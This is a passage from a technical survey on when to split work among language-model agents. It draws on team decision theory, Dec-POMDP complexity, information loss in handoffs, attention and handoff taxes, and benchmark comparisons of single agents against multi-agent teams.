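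The best linear rules are also person-by-person optimal, because if either agent's rule is linear, the other can do no better than a linear reply. As with the company table, tuning one prompt at a time can therefore get stuck, here at 0.96, because the ±5 rule requires changing both prompts so that A rounds and B expects rounded values.

Kron and colleagues also improve one controller at a time, but they change the problem gradually to avoid poor stopping points. They begin at k = 3, where A should barely change the number, then lower k in stages to 0.2, starting each stage from the previous stage's rules. A developer could try something similar by first tuning agents on an easier version of the job, though this isn't guaranteed to find the best rules.

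Longer chains of agents have more local optima in which a search for the best plan can get stuck. Zhu and Başar studied three controllers in a row, each of which sees only a noisy version of what the previous one left behind. Even when the first two were limited to linear rules, there were three local optima at the parameter values they tested. In one, the first controller fixes nearly all of the error. In another, the first two share the work, and in the third, they both leave it to the last. Sharing is best only when the variance of the initial error (σ²) is between about 21.9 and 28.2. Outside that range, one of the other two plans is best, so a modest change in how wrong the file usually is at the start can call for a completely different division of labour.

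In a real project, A would write a comment next to the number. Witsenhausen's problem rules this out, because the number is the only channel from A to B. The problem is therefore a good guide to what happens when agents lack a proper channel, but not to what they should do when they have one. Without one, whatever A leaves in the shared file becomes the message, and A may have to do its work less well or with more effort to make that message readable. Ordinary coding conventions also make messages readable, but with little effort. For example, if all stored corrections are multiples of 10, B can recognise a reading of 39.6 as 40.

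### Passing on the evidence

Zhu and Başar show that the cost falls to zero if B also learns x₀, the error A found when it opened the file. A leaves the file alone, and B subtracts x₀. A doesn't have to report what it did, because B knows A's rule and can work that out from x₀.

Ho and Chu made this into a general condition in 1972. They call agent j a precedent of agent i if j's action affects i's observation, directly or through other agents. An information structure is *partially nested* if every agent knows everything its precedents knew when they acted. Witsenhausen's problem is not partially nested, because A's action affects B's test result and B doesn't know x₀.

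Partial nesting turns a dynamic team back into a static one. Because B has A's evidence, it can apply A's rule to work out what A did, then remove the effect of that action from its own observation. The rest of the observation depends only on the world, as it would if A had never acted. If other agents' actions affected what A saw, B does the same for them, starting with those that acted first.

In an LQG problem, Radner's theorem then applies, so there is a unique best set of rules, and those rules are linear. The conversion to a static team doesn't itself depend on the cost function, and Ho and Chu note that it also works outside the linear and Gaussian case, provided the agents can undo the effects of earlier actions in this way.

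The condition is only *partial* because agents that don't affect each other's observations need not share anything. In Ho and Chu's example of three linked systems in a row, neighbours share what they know after one time step, but the first and third can wait two, because the third's actions take that long to affect what the first sees. Information has to travel only as fast as the effects do. In a chain of command where information flows down along with the effects of decisions, people on the same level don't need to talk to each other.

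Agents should pass on the evidence along with the result. Suppose A measures the difference between the clocks three times and gets 38, 42 and 95 milliseconds. It dismisses the 95 as a glitch and stores 40. B later finds that some log entries are still misaligned by 55 milliseconds. If B has only the stored 40, it may overwrite it with a number that suits those entries and misalign the rest. With all three measurements, B can see that 40 + 55 = 95, so the 95 was probably real and the clocks differ by 40 milliseconds at some times and 95 at others.

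In Ho and Chu's theorem, B doesn't need the result because it can calculate A's action from the evidence. They warn that this may fail when agents choose at random, since the same evidence can then lead to different actions. Language models often sample their outputs, and even when they don't, no agent can reliably calculate what another will do from a prompt and a set of documents. B therefore needs to see the change to the file as well as the reasons for it.

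A message that summarizes the evidence may leave out the one measurement that matters. Ao and colleagues measure this loss by comparing the probabilities an ideal decision-maker would assign after reading the message with those it would assign after seeing all the evidence. If the team is penalized by the squared error of a probability forecast (the Brier score), the loss is the expected squared difference between the two sets of probabilities. A message is harmless if it leaves those probabilities unchanged, however much text it omits.

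Partial nesting becomes harder to satisfy fully as the chain of agents grows. If ten agents edit the file one after another, the tenth has to receive everything the first nine knew, which gives it as much information as a central planner would have.

### Planning over many steps

A real coding job has many rounds in which both agents read, test and edit. The standard model for this is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, an early version of a paper that appeared in a journal in 2002, define it by:

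- a set of states s, which here would cover the contents of every file and the true clock offsets
- a set of actions for each agent, such as opening a file, editing it or running a test
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ), which give the chance of each next state s′
- a shared reward R(s, a₁, …, aₙ)
- observation probabilities O(o₁, …, oₙ | a₁, …, aₙ, s′), which give the chance of each combination of things the agents might see

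Each agent's rule maps its own history of observations to its next action. The designer wants to know whether any set of rules earns an expected total reward of at least K within a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. With only one agent, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). If that agent also sees the whole state, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP).

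| Problem over a finite horizon | Who sees what | Worst-case complexity |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | One agent sees the whole state | P-complete: solvable in time that grows polynomially |
| POMDP | One agent sees part of the state | PSPACE-complete: solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, probably not in polynomial time |
| Dec-POMDP | Two or more agents each see something different | NEXP-complete: provably not solvable in polynomial time |

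NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and NEXP-complete problems are among the hardest of these. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the problem is NEXP-complete even with only two agents. They expect any exact method to take doubly exponential time in the worst case, compared with exponential time for a POMDP.

The number of possible rules grows rapidly with the number of steps. Suppose each of two agents makes one of two observations at each step and then chooses one of two actions. Over three steps, a rule must specify an action for each of 14 possible observation histories, which allows 16,384 rules per agent and about 268 million pairs of rules. A fourth step raises the number of pairs to over 10¹⁸.

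A single agent also has a huge number of possible rules, but it doesn't have to search through them all. It can condense its history into a belief state, which lists the probability of each state of the world, and then work backwards from the last step to choose the best action for each belief. With two agents, B's beliefs about the file aren't enough, because B also has to predict A's actions. Those depend on what A has seen and on A's rule, which the designer is still choosing. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to this lack of a common belief state.

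The proof by Bernstein and colleagues uses a tiling puzzle. The environment picks two positions on a huge grid and shows one to each agent. Without communicating, each agent names a tile for its position. The tiles must match if the positions are the same and fit together if the positions are neighbours. The agents are certain to succeed only if they have agreed in advance on a valid tiling of the whole grid. Twenty binary digits can specify a grid a million positions wide, so a problem with a very short description can require an enormous plan.

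Neither agent in this puzzle changes what the other sees. Signalling makes Witsenhausen's problem difficult, but the NEXP result holds without it, because choosing two rules that work together over a vast number of possible observations is already hard.

The theorem describes how hard it is to find exact solutions in the hardest cases as problems grow. It doesn't show that planning for two agents and one settings file is hard, or that typical coding jobs resemble the tiling puzzle. It also doesn't show that a central planner would produce better code, because it concerns how hard it is for a designer to find the best rules, not how well a team performs with decent ones. Planning for one agent with a partial view is already PSPACE-complete, yet developers run such agents every day without computing optimal rules for them. Nobody has found the exact optimum for Witsenhausen's problem in 58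 years, but a rule that fits in one sentence has less than half the cost of the best linear rule.

### When the problem gets easier

Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identify classes of the problem whose complexity ranges from NEXP down to P. Two of the properties they study concern how separate the agents are. Transitions are independent if the state divides into one part per agent and each part changes only through its own agent's actions:

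P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) = P₁(s₁′ | s₁, a₁) · P₂(s₂′ | s₂, a₂)

Observations are independent if what each agent sees depends only on its own part and its own actions. The reward may still depend on what both agents do.

If both conditions hold and each agent can see its own part completely, an agent doesn't need to remember its history, because that history reveals nothing more about the other agent. With ten local states and twenty steps, a rule needs 200 entries, one for each state at each step, instead of one for each of more than 10²⁰ histories. A computer can then check a proposed plan in polynomial time, which brings the problem down from NEXP to NP. Goldman and Zilberstein also give two algorithms that find optimal plans in polynomial time for some problems in which agents must reach specified goals.

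The shared settings file breaks both conditions, because A's edit changes a file that B's work depends on and also changes B's test results. Giving each agent its own copy restores independence while they work, but someone still has to merge the copies. The agents are then coupled through the reward, since two edits that each work alone may not work together.

Goldman and Zilberstein find that letting agents communicate, whether directly or through actions, leaves the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class of problem they study. But *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that a channel that makes every observation public turns the decentralised problem back into a centralised one. The two results are compatible if sending messages can carry a penalty. In the worst case, the penalty is so high that the agents should stay silent, which leaves the designer with the original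 problem. Communication is sure to remove the difficulty only when agents share everything without penalty, and messages between language-model agents always carry some penalty.

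## If one agent could see everything, why split the work?

The simplest design is one agent that reads everything and makes every decision, since free information can't hurt an ideal decision-maker. A short, convincing proof by Ao and colleagues supports this design. It shows that without new information from outside, no network of agents can beat an ideal decision-maker who sees the same evidence. The case for splitting work is that real language models are not ideal decision-makers and often become less reliable as their contexts fill up.

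### Why a network can't beat an ideal reader

Let E be all the evidence that enters the network from outside, including the shared prompt, the documents and every tool result that any agent obtains. Let Y be the correct answer, which no agent sees. The agents pass messages around, and the last one takes an action a, for which the network receives a penalty ℓ(a, Y), such as 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The proof has four steps:

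1. Every message depends only on E, on earlier messages and on chance, since language models often sample their outputs. The earlier messages also come from E and chance, so the final action does too. For any given E, the network therefore takes each possible action with a fixed probability, whatever Y turns out to be.
2. For the same E, each action has an average penalty over the answers that E leaves open. The network's own average penalty is a weighted average of these numbers, and the probabilities from step 1 are the weights.
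3. A weighted average can't be lower than the lowest number in it. The ideal decision-maker works out the average penalty of every action and takes the action with the lowest.
4. This holds for every possible E, so it also holds on average.

Suppose the evidence makes answer A 70% likely and answer B 30% likely. An ideal reader picks A and is wrong 30% of the time. A network that picks A in 80% of its runs and B in the rest is wrong 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 38% of the time. Critics and rounds of debate can only change how often the network picks A, so at best they lower its error rate to the ideal reader's 30%.

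The theorem assumes that the ideal decision-maker receives every page and search result that any agent in the network found. It therefore doesn't settle how ten agents searching in ten places compare with one agent searching in one place, because the ten may add to E.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives an example in which seeing everything is necessary. Three agents each hold a random 0 or 1, and the answer is whether the number of 1s is odd. Any one or two of the numbers reveal nothing about the answer, but all three determine it. An agent that judged its own number by itself would see no reason to report it.

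Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that messages add no information when all the agents have the same evidence, but points out that this holds only for an ideal reader. A real model can often improve its answer by doing more computation on the same text, and exchanging messages is one way to do that.

### What a message loses

Suppose one agent has evidence H and sends another agent a message M. Ao and colleagues define the communication loss as the increase in the lowest achievable average penalty when the decision-maker has M instead of H. Besides the squared-error case, they work it out for the logarithmic penalty, under which a forecaster who gave the correct answer a probability q loses −ln q. The communication loss is then

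I(Y; H | M)

This is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the evidence would still reveal about the answer to someone who already has the message. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

For example, suppose an agent reads a study of a claim. Half the time the study is strong and makes the claim 90% likely to be true. Otherwise it is weak and leaves the claim at 50%. Either way, the agent reports only that "a study supports the claim". The recipient's best estimate is then 70%, and the report loses about 0.10 nats of information on average.

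Whether this matters depends on the decision. If the recipient only has to guess true or false, "true" is a best guess in both cases, and the short message loses nothing. If the recipient should publish the claim only when the probability is above 80%, it needs to know which kind of study the agent found. An agent therefore can't write a good summary without knowing what the reader has to decide.

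In a chain of agents that each see only the previous message, the logarithmic losses add up. No loss can be negative, so a later agent can't restore information that an earlier one dropped, however carefully it reasons.

### A relay without the question

Ao and colleagues tested relays on 200 four-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of academic and professional knowledge. The main tests used OpenAI's small model gpt-4.1-mini.

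| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One agent | 90.7% |
| Relay of two agents | 41.2% |
| Relay of three agents | 43.5% |
| Relay of five agents | 22.5% |

With the reasoning model o4-mini, accuracy fell from 89.9% for one agent to 37.0% for a relay of three. A score of 22.5% is about what guessing would achieve on questions with four options.

The prompts in the appendix explain much of the result. Only the first agent saw the question. Its prompt told it to write two or three paragraphs on what the question was asking and which fields of knowledge were relevant, and included the sentence "Do NOT answer the question." In the relay of three, the second agent reasoned about the choices using only that analysis, and the third picked a letter using only the second agent's text. The first prompt didn't tell the agent to copy out the question or its four lettered options, and if the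 agent left the options out, the later agents could only guess which letter was correct.

The experiment illustrates the theorem well, since a relay that loses the question loses almost everything. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary subagents, because an orchestrator normally keeps the user's request and can give each worker a copy.

A second version of the relay supports this reading. The first agent gave a probability for each of the four options, and the later agents passed on those numbers instead of prose. On 50 of the questions, a three-agent relay using numbers got 75.2% right, compared with 58.1% for prose. Four numbers worked better than several paragraphs because the numbers contained what the last agent needed.

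Ao and colleagues tested the value of new information by inventing 200 entities that could not have appeared in any model's training data. One agent answered 24.3% of questions about them correctly without a lookup tool and 82.7% with it. The model could already answer most of the MMLU questions, and access to Wikipedia did not improve on the 90.7% baseline.

### The same argument with equal budgets

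Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, make a similar argument for systems that use the same number of thinking tokens (tokens used for intermediate reasoning). A single agent with the full context could write the same messages that a group of agents would derive from it, then use them as the group's last agent would. It would give each answer as often as the group does, so the best use of the full context must be at least as good as the best use of the messages. Token counts don't appear in the proof, but an agent that imitated the group this way would need roughly as many tokens as the group.

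Tran and Kiela explicitly state the premise that the single agent must have "perfect context utilization", meaning that it makes full use of everything in its context. A single agent mostly did better in their tests on questions that require several linked facts, but they also looked for the point where the premise fails.

In one experiment, a single agent and a sequential relay had the same budget of 1,000 thinking tokens to work with text corrupted in four ways. The single agent did better when 30% of the tokens were masked or replaced with random ones, but the relay did better at 70%. An ideal reader of the corrupted text would still have matched the relay, so the reversal must come from how the model used the text.

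The other two kinds of corruption helped the relay less. Deleting words never gave it a clear lead, and the single agent stayed ahead when irrelevant sentences on similar topics were added. That last test is the closest of the four to an ordinary long context, so it remains unclear from the experiment whether length alone can put the relay ahead.

### The attention tax and the handoff tax

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, replace the ideal reader with an agent that becomes less reliable as its context load grows. In their model, a task is a chain of L steps that must all succeed. A step fails with probability ε(c) when the context holds c tokens. They convert this into a log-loss:

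g(c) = −ln(1 − ε(c))

When the failure rate is small, the log-loss is almost equal to it, so a 1% chance of failure gives a log-loss of about 0.01. Log-losses add up across steps, and if their total is G, the whole task succeeds with probability e^(−G).

The paper's running example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The instructions take up 1,000 tokens, and each transaction adds k = 400. The log-loss rises linearly, g(c) = 0.002 + λc, with slope λ = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per token. These values are plausible illustrations, not measurements.

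A single agent has 1,000 + 400t tokens in its context at transaction t, which gives a log-loss of 0.007 + 0.002t. Its chance of failure is about 1% on the first transaction, 5% on the 22nd and 19% on the 100th.

The alternative is to start a fresh agent for every transaction and give it a 300-token summary of the work so far. Its context never holds more than 1,700 tokens, so its log-loss stays at 0.0105. The attention tax is the extra log-loss that the single agent has at the same step:

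attention tax at step t = (0.007 + 0.002t) − 0.0105 = 0.002t − 0.0035

Each fresh agent after the first also adds a handoff tax, h = 0.02, for what the summary leaves out. At step 11 the attention tax is 0.0185, less than the handoff tax. At step 12 it rises to 0.0205, more than the handoff tax, so from then on it is worth handing off to a fresh agent.

That doesn't mean splitting wins on a ledger of 12 transactions, because by then the chain has made ten handoffs that each lost more than they gained. It needs about ten more steps to recover. Over a ledger of L transactions, the total advantage of splitting is

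(L − 1)(0.001L − 0.0215)

This is positive when L is greater than 21.5, so one agent does better on ledgers of up to 21 transactions, and a chain of single-transaction agents does better from 22 onwards. At 22 the chain is only slightly better, with a 52.2% chance of success compared with 51.7% for the single agent.

For any straight-line curve with summaries of s tokens, the crossover comes at the first whole number of steps above 2(h + λs)/(λk), or at two steps if that is larger. A steeper curve or more text per step makes it come earlier, and worse summaries make it come later. If the curve is flat, the model is equally reliable at any length, so handoffs lose information without any offsetting gain. The single agent then does better at every length, as Ao and colleagues and Tran and Kiela conclude.

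### How many steps each agent should take

A fresh agent for every transaction is wasteful, because it makes 99 handoffs on a ledger of 100. If each agent handles m transactions, its growing context adds about λkm/2 to the average step, while the handoff adds h/m. The sum is lowest when the two are equal:

m = √(2h/λk) = √(0.04/0.002) ≈ 4.5

The table applies the model to a ledger of 100 transactions.

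| Transactions per agent | Handoffs | Chance that the whole ledger is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 49 | 11.9% |
| 4 | 24 | 16.1% |
| 5 | 19 | 16.2% |
| 10 | 9 | 12.1% |
| 20 | 4 | 5.0% |
| 50 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 0 | 0.002% |

Anything from two to ten transactions per agent gives at least an 11% chance of success, so a designer doesn't need to find the exact optimum. Larger chunks also let splitting beat a single agent on shorter ledgers. With five transactions per agent, it already does so on ledgers of eight transactions.

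Chunk size matters in another way if reliability falls at first and then levels off. Anchan and Sen give an example in which the attention tax never exceeds 0.163 per step and the handoff penalty is 0.204. Using a fresh agent for every step never helps, because each handoff loses more than the tax it avoids. Giving each agent two steps avoids the tax twice per handoff, and this beats using a single agent on every task of 28 steps or more. Splitting can therefore be worthwhile even when the tax on each step is smaller than the handoff penalty, provided each agent takes enough steps.

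Summaries have a best length too. A longer summary preserves more information, but the next agent has to keep it in context through every step. Adding detail helps only while each extra token prevents more errors than it causes.

All of this depends on how quickly failures increase as the context grows, which varies with the job and the definition of failure. In a pilot, Anchan and Sen gave gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters, the same 100 arithmetic problems with different amounts of irrelevant text in front. Between almost no padding and about 63,000 tokens of it, the rate of wrong numbers rose from 5.5% to 6.0%, while the share of responses without the required answer line rose from 0% to 25.5%. Most of those responses still had the right number, but a program that looked for the answer line would have rejected them.

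The attention tax here would be large for a user who feeds the answers into another program, but absent for one who cares only about the number. Repeating the format instruction next to the question might be a simpler fix than adding agents.

### Testing the model on real ledgers

Anchan and Sen then ran gpt-oss-20b on ledgers with 20, 50 and 100 transactions, using 100 ledgers of each length. Some transactions depended on earlier ones. For example, a hold removes money from the balance, and a release returns it three to twelve transactions later. The release gives only the hold's ID number, so the agent has to find the amount in its context or in a handoff note.

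One system used a single growing conversation. The other started a fresh agent after every five transactions. The outgoing agent wrote a note with the balance, all open holds and the details of the last twelve transactions.

To predict which system would win, they first measured how often the single agent failed at each context load. Its failure rate rose from 2.7% below 2,000 tokens to 71% above 36,000. The rise was far steeper than in the pilot, perhaps because every step depended on the earlier material, which in the pilot was irrelevant padding.

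Anchan and Sen measured the handoff tax on a separate set of ledgers by running the same five transactions twice, once with the full history and once with a note instead. The agents with a note made fewer errors, 2.0% per step compared with 5.2%, because their contexts were much shorter. After correcting for the difference in load, Anchan and Sen estimated a handoff tax of 0.036 nats. From this estimate and the failure curve, they predicted that splitting the work would start to give better results at a depth of 10 transactions.

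The table's predicted and observed columns leave out percentage fees, because a fee on a wrong balance counts as wrong even if the agent calculated it correctly. For both columns, every note must also carry the balance forward correctly.

| Transactions | One agent: predicted | One agent: observed | Five per agent: predicted | Five per agent: observed | Final balance right: one agent | Final balance right: five per agent |
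|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% | 0% | 10% |

The split system won at all three lengths, and the predictions were off by at most nine percentage points. The split system also read much less text. On ledgers of 100 transactions, it processed about 200,000 prompt tokens per ledger, while the single agent processed about two million because it reread its history at every step.

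This is good evidence that the attention tax can outweigh the handoff tax, but weaker evidence for the crossover at 10. All three tests were beyond that point, so nobody has observed the single agent winning on short ledgers and losing on longer ones. The uncertainty range for the crossover runs from 6 to 27, and the range for the handoff tax includes zero. Anchan and Sen also settled the details of their analysis after all the runs had finished. Their predictions used no results from the split system's runs on the test ledgers, but they were not published in advance.

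The budgets were not quite equal either. Both systems had the same token limit for each transaction, but the notes did not count toward it. On ledgers of 20 transactions, the split system generated twice as many tokens as the single agent. By 100 transactions, the totals were about the same, because the single agent wrote longer reasoning as its context grew.

The design of the note matters at least as much as these statistical details. Reversals and releases reach back at most twelve transactions, and the experimenters, who knew this, told the agents to list the last twelve in the note. If the steps of a job depended on each other in ways the designer didn't know about, the designer wouldn't know what to ask for, and handoffs could hurt the results much more.

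The results also come from one task and one small model at its lowest reasoning setting. A stronger model may have a flatter curve, which would move the crossover to longer ledgers, perhaps longer than anyone uses. The method generalizes better than the number 10, since a developer can measure both taxes for a new model and job before choosing a design.

### A million steps without an error

The most extreme split so far gives each agent a single move in the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports completing it without a mistake using gpt-4.1-mini.

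A long chain needs extraordinary reliability. A model that gets 999 moves out of 1,000 right has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. Meyerson and colleagues therefore asked for several independent answers to each step and accepted one only when it was three votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p, errors are independent and all wrong answers agree (the worst case), the correct answer wins a vote with a required lead of k with probability

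1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.999 and a required lead of three votes (k = 3), a wrong answer wins about once in a billion votes, and the whole run succeeds about 99.9% of the time. With a required lead of two, the run succeeds only about 35% of the time.

The system, MAKER, also threw out answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. One step still took 18 votes to settle, which suggests some errors had a common cause.

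Voting worked only because each agent also started with all the information that mattered. Anchan and Sen point out that even with perfect steps, a chain of L single-step agents succeeds with probability at most e^(−(L−1)h), where h is the handoff tax. At the ledger example's tax of 0.02, a million-step run would effectively never succeed. A tax of one in 100,000 would give it at most about a 0.003% chance, and a 95% chance would require a tax of no more than about one in 20 million.

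MAKER keeps communication loss close to zero by giving each agent the complete state of the puzzle (the positions of all 20 disks), along with the previous move and a fixed strategy. The strategy alternates between moving the smallest disk to the next peg and making the only legal move with another disk, so an agent needs to know the previous move but nothing earlier. At step 500,000, an agent with this information can choose as well as an ideal reader of all 499,999 earlier moves.

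Each agent must return the new position along with its move, and the vote covers both. This gives an agent two chances to make a mistake, but it also makes mistakes easier to catch. The program rejects any position that doesn't contain every disk from 1 to 20 exactly once, and it couldn't check a prose summary this way.

The square-root rule fits this design, because when the handoff tax is near zero, the best chunk is as small as possible. Voting also favours small chunks, because Meyerson and colleagues count two answers as the same only if they match exactly, and long sequences of moves match less often than single moves.

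Handing over the complete state works only if the agents can write it down correctly, and few jobs have a state as small and easy to copy as the Towers of Hanoi. According to *LEAD* (2026), models make most of their errors in that puzzle when choosing a move, but in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, they make most of them when updating the position. Each disk has its own number, while checkers of the same colour look identical, and models miscopy long rows of them.

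Meyerson and colleagues also gave MAKER help that most agents don't get, by supplying the strategy and dividing the task in advance. A short program can solve the puzzle without a language model. They were testing whether models can carry out a known plan over a very long run, not whether models can come up with one. For a research report, nobody knows in advance what the complete state should contain.

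### Clearing one agent's context

MAKER's agents all used the same model, and their prompts differed only in the puzzle position and previous move. A single agent that cleared its context after every move and carried forward only the position and previous move would receive the same text at every step, so it would do equally well. Likewise, in the ledger model, ten agents with ten transactions each have the same chance of success as one agent that clears its context nine times and continues from its own notes. Anchan and Sen therefore count an agent that resets its context as a split system and call the second agent "incidental".

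Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, built an agent that works this way. It can open a branch for a subtask, such as searching for one fact or exploring a codebase. When it finishes, it writes a short summary of the outcome, and the scaffold removes the branch's intermediate steps from the context. The researchers compared it with an agent that used the same 36-billion-parameter model but kept its whole history. The folding agent's context never exceeded about 32,000 tokens, while the other agent's could hold up to 327,000.

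| Agent | Web-research questions | Software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, no extra training | 47.8% | 55.2% |
| Folding, no extra training | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| Full history, after training | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Folding, after training | 62.0% | 58.0% |

Without extra training, folding made the agent worse on both benchmarks. The model wasn't yet good at choosing when to open a branch or what to keep from it, so it lost more in the handoffs than it gained from a shorter context. Training penalized the agent for filling the main context with material that belonged in a branch and for straying from a branch's subtask. After training, the folding agent was clearly ahead on research questions but led by only three of the 500 software tasks. It also made almost twice as many tool calls on the research questions, so some of its lead there may come from searching more.

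The loss from handoffs therefore depends partly on the model's skill. If a developer tries subagents with an untrained model and gets poor results, the model's summaries may be more to blame than the decision to split the work.

*AgentFold* (2025) reports a similar pattern for an agent that condenses its own history as it works. The agent kept improving up to 256 turns, while an agent based on the model GLM-4.5, which retained its full history, stopped improving and failed beyond 64 turns.

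Separate agents still have advantages over a folding agent, which clears its own context. They can work at the same time, whereas the folding agent finishes one branch before it continues. They can also have different tools or models. But each of the folding agent's branches starts with everything in the main context, like a forked subagent in Claude Code, so the agent doesn't have to write down the background for each subtask.

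An agent that clears its context is no longer strictly a central planner, because it makes its later decisions without all the relevant information. In team theory, the agent before the reset and the agent after it are two team members, and the note it leaves itself is the message between them. The advice to pass on evidence along with results therefore applies to these notes too. Saving the full record to a file would let the agent look up details the note leaves out, as long as something in the note gave it a reason to look.

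## What do controlled comparisons of one agent and many show?

A team of agents usually uses more tokens than a single agent, so a higher score for the team doesn't prove that dividing the work helped. Anchan and Sen attribute much of the disagreement among theorists to differences in what their comparisons hold constant. One example is Tang and colleagues' proof that the relative advantage of a multi-agent system grows without limit as a task gets longer. In the proof, several agents answer every step, and an aggregator has a fixed chance of picking the right answer if at least one agent found it.

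Suppose an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and the task has 20 steps. Working alone, it completes the task with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Three such agents with independent errors complete it about 98% of the time if an aggregator always picks a right answer at each step when at least one agent has produced one. However, the three agents make 60 model calls, while the single agent makes 20. A single agent that tried every step three times and used the same aggregator would also reach 98%.

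A fair comparison gives the single agent and the team the same documents, tools and budget. The budget can be tokens, money or time, but a test can't equalise all three, because ten agents working in parallel should finish sooner than one agent that uses the same number of tokens. Even with the same budget, their scores can come from very different amounts of work, because the single agent may declare the task finished after using a tenth of its budget while the team uses all of it.

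### Six kinds of task

In the broadest comparison so far, Kim and colleagues ran their five arrangements on six benchmarks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four of the benchmarks and eight models on the other two, for a total of 260 configurations. They kept the prompts, tools and total step limit the same throughout.

The last two columns of the table give relative changes. On Finance-Agent, for example, +80.8% means that success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

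| Benchmark | Typical task | Tools | One agent's success | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | An entry-level analyst's research | 5 | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many web pages | 3 | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Workbench | Common office tasks | 16 | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software bugs | 7 | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
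| Terminal-Bench | System administration by command line | 2 | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 4 | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Across all benchmarks and team arrangements, teams performed 0.3% worse than a single agent on average, but results varied widely by task. Every kind of team did much better than a single agent on financial research and much worse on PlanCraft, the crafting benchmark, where even the best teams, the hybrid ones, succeeded only 34.6% of the time. Decentralized teams did best on web research and office tasks, with gains of 9.2% and 5.6% over a single agent.

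Independent teams would probably do better in practice, where a model usually reads the workers' outputs and can notice contradictions.

Kim and colleagues looked at records of individual runs to see why splitting helped in one case and hurt in the other. To make a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe (six blocks of diorite in a 2 × 3 pattern), moved the blocks onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralized team gave the lookup to one agent, an inventory check to a second and the crafting to a third. But the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had anything useful to do. The team still had to use part of its limited budget for messages about who was doing what.

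On a financial question, a single agent searched for news about a merger, looked at the company's filings in little depth, and then followed one lead after another for five more turns. In a centralized team, one agent studied news and regulation, another read the filings, a third assessed the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. These inquiries hardly affect one another, so the job resembles the two-chapter example with a coupling near zero. The three agents also had time to find more evidence than one.

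Coordination took up a lot of the teams' effort. On average, a single agent needed 7.2 turns per task, a centralized team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. From a curve fitted to these numbers, Kim and colleagues predict about 157 turns for a team of ten. With more than three or four agents, they expect each agent's share of a fixed budget to be too small for careful reasoning.

These turn counts also make it unclear how equal the budgets were. Kim and colleagues describe the total reasoning tokens as matched, but they report 21.5 successes per 1,000 tokens for centralized teams and 67.7 for single agents. Since the two had almost the same overall success rate, the teams must have used about three times as many tokens. Most likely, both had the same limit and the single agents stopped well short of it. If so, the teams' gains on financial research may come partly from doing more work, and their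 losses on PlanCraft look even worse.

### Can a developer predict which arrangement will win?

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts success from a model's general capability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's success rate, and measures of coordination such as extra turns. In this regression, additional agents help less when the single agent is already good. With each variable measured in standard deviations from its average, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

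0.040 − 0.236·P

where P is the single agent's success rate. The effect falls to zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that level, the regression predicts that more agents make the results worse. A good single agent leaves fewer failures for its teammates to prevent, but the team still has to spend as much on coordination.

The rule gave the right answer for about 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The threshold's exact position is much less certain, because the 95% interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone could move the threshold by almost a full standard deviation. Decentralized teams also did slightly better than single agents on Workbench, where single agents had a success rate of 62.9%.

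Kim and colleagues call this saturation effect their most robust finding because the coefficient for single-agent success remains significant under two separate statistical corrections. However, that coefficient is positive, and by itself it means only that teams tend to do well on the same tasks as single agents. The 45% threshold depends on the −0.236 coefficient, which was no longer clearly significant after correction. It is sensible to expect a team to add less when one agent already does well, but 45% shouldn't be treated as a precise cutoff.

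Kim and colleagues also conclude that teams are at a disadvantage on tasks with many tools. Each agent has only part of the budget, so it may run out before completing a long series of tool calls. The evidence for this is weak. Each benchmark has its own number of tools, so the regression can't easily separate the effect of tools from the other differences between the six benchmarks. Teams roughly matched single agents on Workbench, which has 16 tools, but did far worse than single agents on PlanCraft, which has 4. The regression term is also hard to interpret the way they suggest. The coefficient on efficiency multiplied by the number of tools is negative, which, taken literally, means that efficient arrangements such as the single agent do relatively worse as the number of tools grows. Kim and colleagues themselves recommend a decentralized team in their example of a task with 16 tools.

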